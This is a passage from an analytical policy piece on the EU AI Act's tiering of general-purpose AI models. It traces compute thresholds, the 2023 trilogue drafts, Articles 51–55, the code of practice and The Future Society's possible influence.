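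Such a model can be far below a threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each *token*, a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 14 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the final AI Act presumes systemic risk. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared two ways of training small models on the outputs of larger ones, with equal compute budgets. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, models that learned to reason step by step gave the best available trade-off between accuracy and compute.

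The Commission's 2025 guidelines deal with part of the problem by treating a distilled model as part of the original if the same provider makes both, but they don't do this when another company does the distilling. A threshold low enough to catch every such model would also catch many harmless ones.

Reasoning models can have capabilities that a training-compute threshold misses, a problem that received little attention in 2023. They spend extra compute each time they answer a question, by working through intermediate steps or producing several answers and choosing the best. Bas had warned that fine-tuning a model or building it into an agent could expand its abilities after release, but the main arguments of the time were about training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses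 enough compute when it answers. These figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is real. The extra training that prepares a model to work this way can take very little compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so counting it would barely change the training total.

The Future Society's promise to update the threshold does not solve this problem, because no figure for training compute can show how much computing a user will buy later. Extra computing also improves the largest models, so a threshold would still identify many of the most capable ones. Ansari considers it useful for a first selection, but it can no longer be the only test.

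The argument that compute is a first filter works better for false positives than for false negatives. If a threshold catches a harmless model, an evaluation can establish that and regulators can relax the duties. But if it misses a dangerous model, that model may never be evaluated. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a threshold works only if the models below it remain non-dangerous. Distillation and reasoning make that condition harder to meet, unless regulators can also place individual models in the upper tier for reasons other than compute.

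Companies have mostly worried about the opposite error, that the threshold covers too many models. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which Microsoft sent to the German economics ministry in June 2025 according to the Lobbyregister of the German parliament, asked the EU to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft said the lower figure would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. A higher threshold would shorten the list of regulated models, but it would also let more distilled and reasoning models fall below it.

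### Capability tests as an alternative

If lawmakers insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted it based on performance tests, just as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how manufacturers build them. Performance is closer than compute to what the law is meant to address, and testing it would catch a small model with dangerous abilities. But Google described benchmarks and evaluations as "still very nascent" and expected any method written into the law to become outdated quickly. It also conceded that a less capable model can be more dangerous than a more capable one if it is used in a sensitive setting.

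Capability tests were still not ready in 2025. Microsoft considered them the best measure, but supported compute "for now" because models soon reach the top scores on existing benchmarks and no standard method had emerged. It asked for capability tests as an optional alternative. Microsoft is a large developer with an interest in looser rules, so its acceptance of compute, even temporarily, is good evidence for The Future Society's practical argument.

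Capability tests also require an existing model, so the two measures work best together. Regulators can use compute to decide which models need early scrutiny, and tests to decide what further duties are justified. Meyers and colleagues expect the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, to shift towards direct assessment as it gains experience. There are few enough frontier providers for regulators to examine their models individually.

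## From the 2023 drafts to the law in force

Less than three weeks after the blueprint appeared, the Spanish presidency of the Council of the European Union proposed its own tiered scheme in a note to national ambassadors dated 17 October 2023. The note, which the Council published, set out "landing zones", possible compromises without legal wording, for the trilogue a week later.

### The Spanish presidency's three tiers

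The first tier covered every foundation model. Providers would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard benchmarks, and give downstream providers information and a chance to test the model.

The second tier covered "very capable" foundation models and added outside scrutiny. Testers vetted by a new AI Office would look for weaknesses before release, and independent auditors would check compliance afterwards. Providers would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks.

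The presidency wanted to identify these models by training compute but gave no figure. It wanted to set the threshold at the compute it expected the best models of 2024 or 2025 to use, so the tier might have been empty at first. A provider whose model exceeded the threshold could try to show that the model did not belong in the tier. In exceptional cases, for instance after a warning from scientists, the AI Office could add a model to the tier even if it fell below the threshold.

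The third tier covered general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets, marking them as open to negotiation. These systems would need outside testing and risk management even if they were built on a modest model. The blueprint's tier for systems instead covered all generative AI systems and gave them the lightest duties.

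### Retreat in November

The trilogue of 24 October seemed to bring a deal closer. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, the Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, and the presidency followed with a draft on 5 November. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* describes a proposal from this period that gave the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties. Red teams for "high-impact" models could now be internal or external, so outside testing was no longer required.

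Italy, France and Germany then opposed tiers. On 19 November the Commission responded with a weaker version, in which the most powerful models would face only an additional non-binding code of conduct, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Two officials who attended a meeting on 21 November expected the negotiations to centre on this version. Many in the Parliament wanted stricter rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, had told TIME a week earlier that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models", and called that unacceptable.

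The presidency's next text, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 28 November, restored some binding duties. It divided models into two tiers and used the terms now in the law, *general-purpose AI model* and *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. A model would be presumed to belong to the upper tier if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP or it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

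Every provider would have to evaluate its model, document it, respect copyright and make generated content detectable. Providers in the upper tier would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models against cyberattacks and help the Commission prepare codes of practice. The draft did not require adversarial testing (red-teaming). The presidency said the provisions contained "only very limited obligations".

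### From 10^26 to 10^25

Eight days later, as the final trilogue began, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December cut the compute threshold by a factor of ten, to 10^25 FLOP. It also dropped the presumption based on business users and added adversarial testing and energy reporting to the duties of the upper tier. But it required model evaluation only for the upper tier, so providers below the threshold would have less to do than under the November text.

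Two procedural changes fit the blueprint's reasoning about compute. Providers would have to notify the Commission once they knew that a model would cross the threshold, which they can know in advance only because training compute is predictable. The Commission would update the threshold by adopting delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The November draft had used implementing acts, which the Parliament cannot veto.

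The Future Society had counted the models above each possible threshold in the cost memo. Its figures for December 2023 cover private companies only.

| Threshold | Models above it | Companies | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 0 | Draft of 28 November |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2, one unconfirmed | 2 | Draft of 6 December and final Act |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 | 6 | Recommendation in the cost memo |

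The November draft's compute threshold would therefore have put no model in the upper tier, although popular models could still have qualified through their business users. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps a model from the American developer Inflection. A threshold of 10^24 would have added models from Anthropic, Baidu, Google and Microsoft.

These counts are estimates, because developers often do not publish their training compute, and Bas had found only seven models above 10^24. They are also hard to reconcile with the blueprint, which put about ten providers in its top tier, Type-II. Six companies had models above 10^24, so either Type-II started lower than that or The Future Society counted differently in the two documents.

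### Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 51 kept the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
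- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other capability tests;
- its reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

This power partly addresses the objection that a compute threshold misses distilled and reasoning models. But the Commission first has to find out that such a model is dangerous, and providers have no duty to test models below the threshold for danger.

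Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission. A provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, compares this to the procedure for contesting a designation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, and suggests that lawmakers allowed this argument because they knew little about systemic risks.

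All providers of GPAI models have four main duties under Article 53. They write technical documentation for the authorities, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The recruitment firm from the earlier example would now learn more about the model it uses. The Parliament's Article 28b would have required the developer to look for bias against job applicants, but the final law does not. The developer has to document methods for detecting bias only if it uses such methods. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

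Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Energy consumption moved to the technical documentation that all providers must write, except those of some open models.

Kutterer found the definitions circular. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and systemic risks as risks specific to those capabilities. Yet most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. On a strict reading, a provider could argue that a familiar risk such as disinformation is not specific to its advanced model and so falls outside Article 55.

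The threshold also drew criticism for being too high. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, dated two days after the deal, Hacker (2023), a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the minimum duties "extremely toothless" and urged the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act. Hacker relied on the cost memo to argue that few models exceeded 10^25 and that compliance would cost little. Hacker also wanted red-teaming for all foundation models and a ban on open release for strong models, starting at around 10^23 FLOP.

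### The blueprint and the law compared

The table marks as unknown the points that The Future Society's public summary of the blueprint leaves out.

| | Blueprint, September 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Two for models, one for generative AI systems | Two for models; separate rules for systems |
| Dividing line | Generality of capabilities, approximated by training compute | High-impact capabilities, presumed from training compute, or a Commission decision |
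| Threshold | Unknown | 10^25 FLOP |
| Updating | Over time, until better metrics exist; procedure unknown | Delegated acts |
| Lower model tier | A subset of the full duties; content unknown | Documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy, training summary |
| Upper model tier | The full set; content unknown | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
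| Outside evaluation | Unknown | Not mandatory in Article 55; expected under the code of practice, with exceptions |
| Open source | Additional measures; content unknown | Exempt from the documentation and information duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Generative systems | The lightest tier of duties | Output must be machine-readable as AI-generated (Article 50) |
| Enforcement | Additional measures; content unknown | Commission, through the AI Office; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

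The blueprint and the Act both separate models from systems, add duties for the strongest models and use compute as a proxy for something harder to measure. They differ most visibly in how they divide the market. The blueprint's lower model tier covered about 14 providers, while the Act's lower tier covers any general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act also requires little of providers whose models fall just below its threshold. The provider of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost half the compute of GPT-4, has no duty under Articles 53 to 55 to run safety tests unless the Commission designates the model.

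### Whether the blueprint influenced the law

The dates are compatible with some influence. The blueprint and the presidency's October note both include nested duties, a compute threshold and a promise to update that threshold.

None of the available accounts credits the blueprint with the two-tier approach. A Parliament official told TIME that the Commission had proposed it because the Council was worried that the Parliament's rules were too broad. Stanford CRFM also attributed a two-tier proposal to the Commission. Kutterer traces the final agreement to the Commission and the Spanish presidency, with substance from the Parliament and a structure similar to that of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

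The compute thresholds could also have come from sources other than The Future Society. Kutterer credits the idea to earlier research on AI governance and points to a July 2023 paper on frontier models that used 10^26 FLOP as an example. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October and the November draft used the same figure. Kutterer cites The Future Society for the range of thresholds under debate, not as the source of the idea. Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, had also written about tiers in July.

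A feature found only in the blueprint would be better evidence than a shared general idea. The closest candidate is the requirement in the 6 December draft that a GPAI model display "significant generality". The phrase was absent from the 28 November draft, and generality was central to the blueprint. But the term follows naturally from "general-purpose", and *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* linked it to a minimum of a billion parameters, not to the blueprint's tests of generalisation.

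The cost memo could have had an effect in the last days of negotiations. It criticised "unreasonably high thresholds", and the threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 in December. But the memo also dates from December, so it had at most a few days to affect the draft of the 6th, and negotiators did not go as low as the 10^24 it recommended. Hacker's statement shows that at least one prominent expert used the memo, but only after the deal. The Future Society later endorsed the outcome in *TFS supports the approval of the AI Act*, but this does not show that it influenced the outcome.

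The evidence suggests at most that The Future Society was one of several advocates of tiers and compute thresholds while negotiators were choosing them. It may have strengthened an idea already circulating in Brussels.

### The rules in operation

The duties for GPAI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers that had put a model on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

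The Act gives no number for the lower boundary, where a model becomes general-purpose, but the Commission set out an indicative test in its guidelines of July 2025. A model meets the test if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose, even if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

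A model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The lower tier therefore includes many models of moderate size, since it starts at a hundredth of the compute threshold for systemic risk. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring generality more directly, by testing a model in four areas, such as attention and quantitative reasoning, and combining the scores into a single measure. The Future Society hoped that this kind of metric would eventually replace compute.

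The *code of practice*, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, came out in the same month. It has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

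The code restores some of the outside scrutiny that negotiators had dropped from the presidency's October outline. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search early and find nobody qualified.

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. Shortly before that date, Uuk argued in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that only enforcement would reveal whether the rules were adequate. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

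The upper tier has grown quickly under a fixed threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, compared with the one or two in the cost memo. Developers have released many large models since, so the number is probably now well above 30. This growth led Microsoft to request a threshold of 10^26, while Hacker's proposal would have made the tier even larger.

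Lawmakers reopened other parts of the Act in 2026 through the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. When the European Commission proposed the changes in 2025, it noted that the duties for GPAI models already applied but most high-risk rules did not. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) listed five topics on which it needed room to negotiate, which did not include the 10^25 threshold. One topic was how to divide powers between the AI Office and national authorities over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Another was a transitional period for generative systems that still need a way to mark their output. This period affects the blueprint's lowest tier.

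Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May that would delay parts of the Act if formally approved, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay mainly for high-risk systems. In the recruitment example, the firm that ranks CVs would get more time to comply, while the model's developer already has duties under Article 53.
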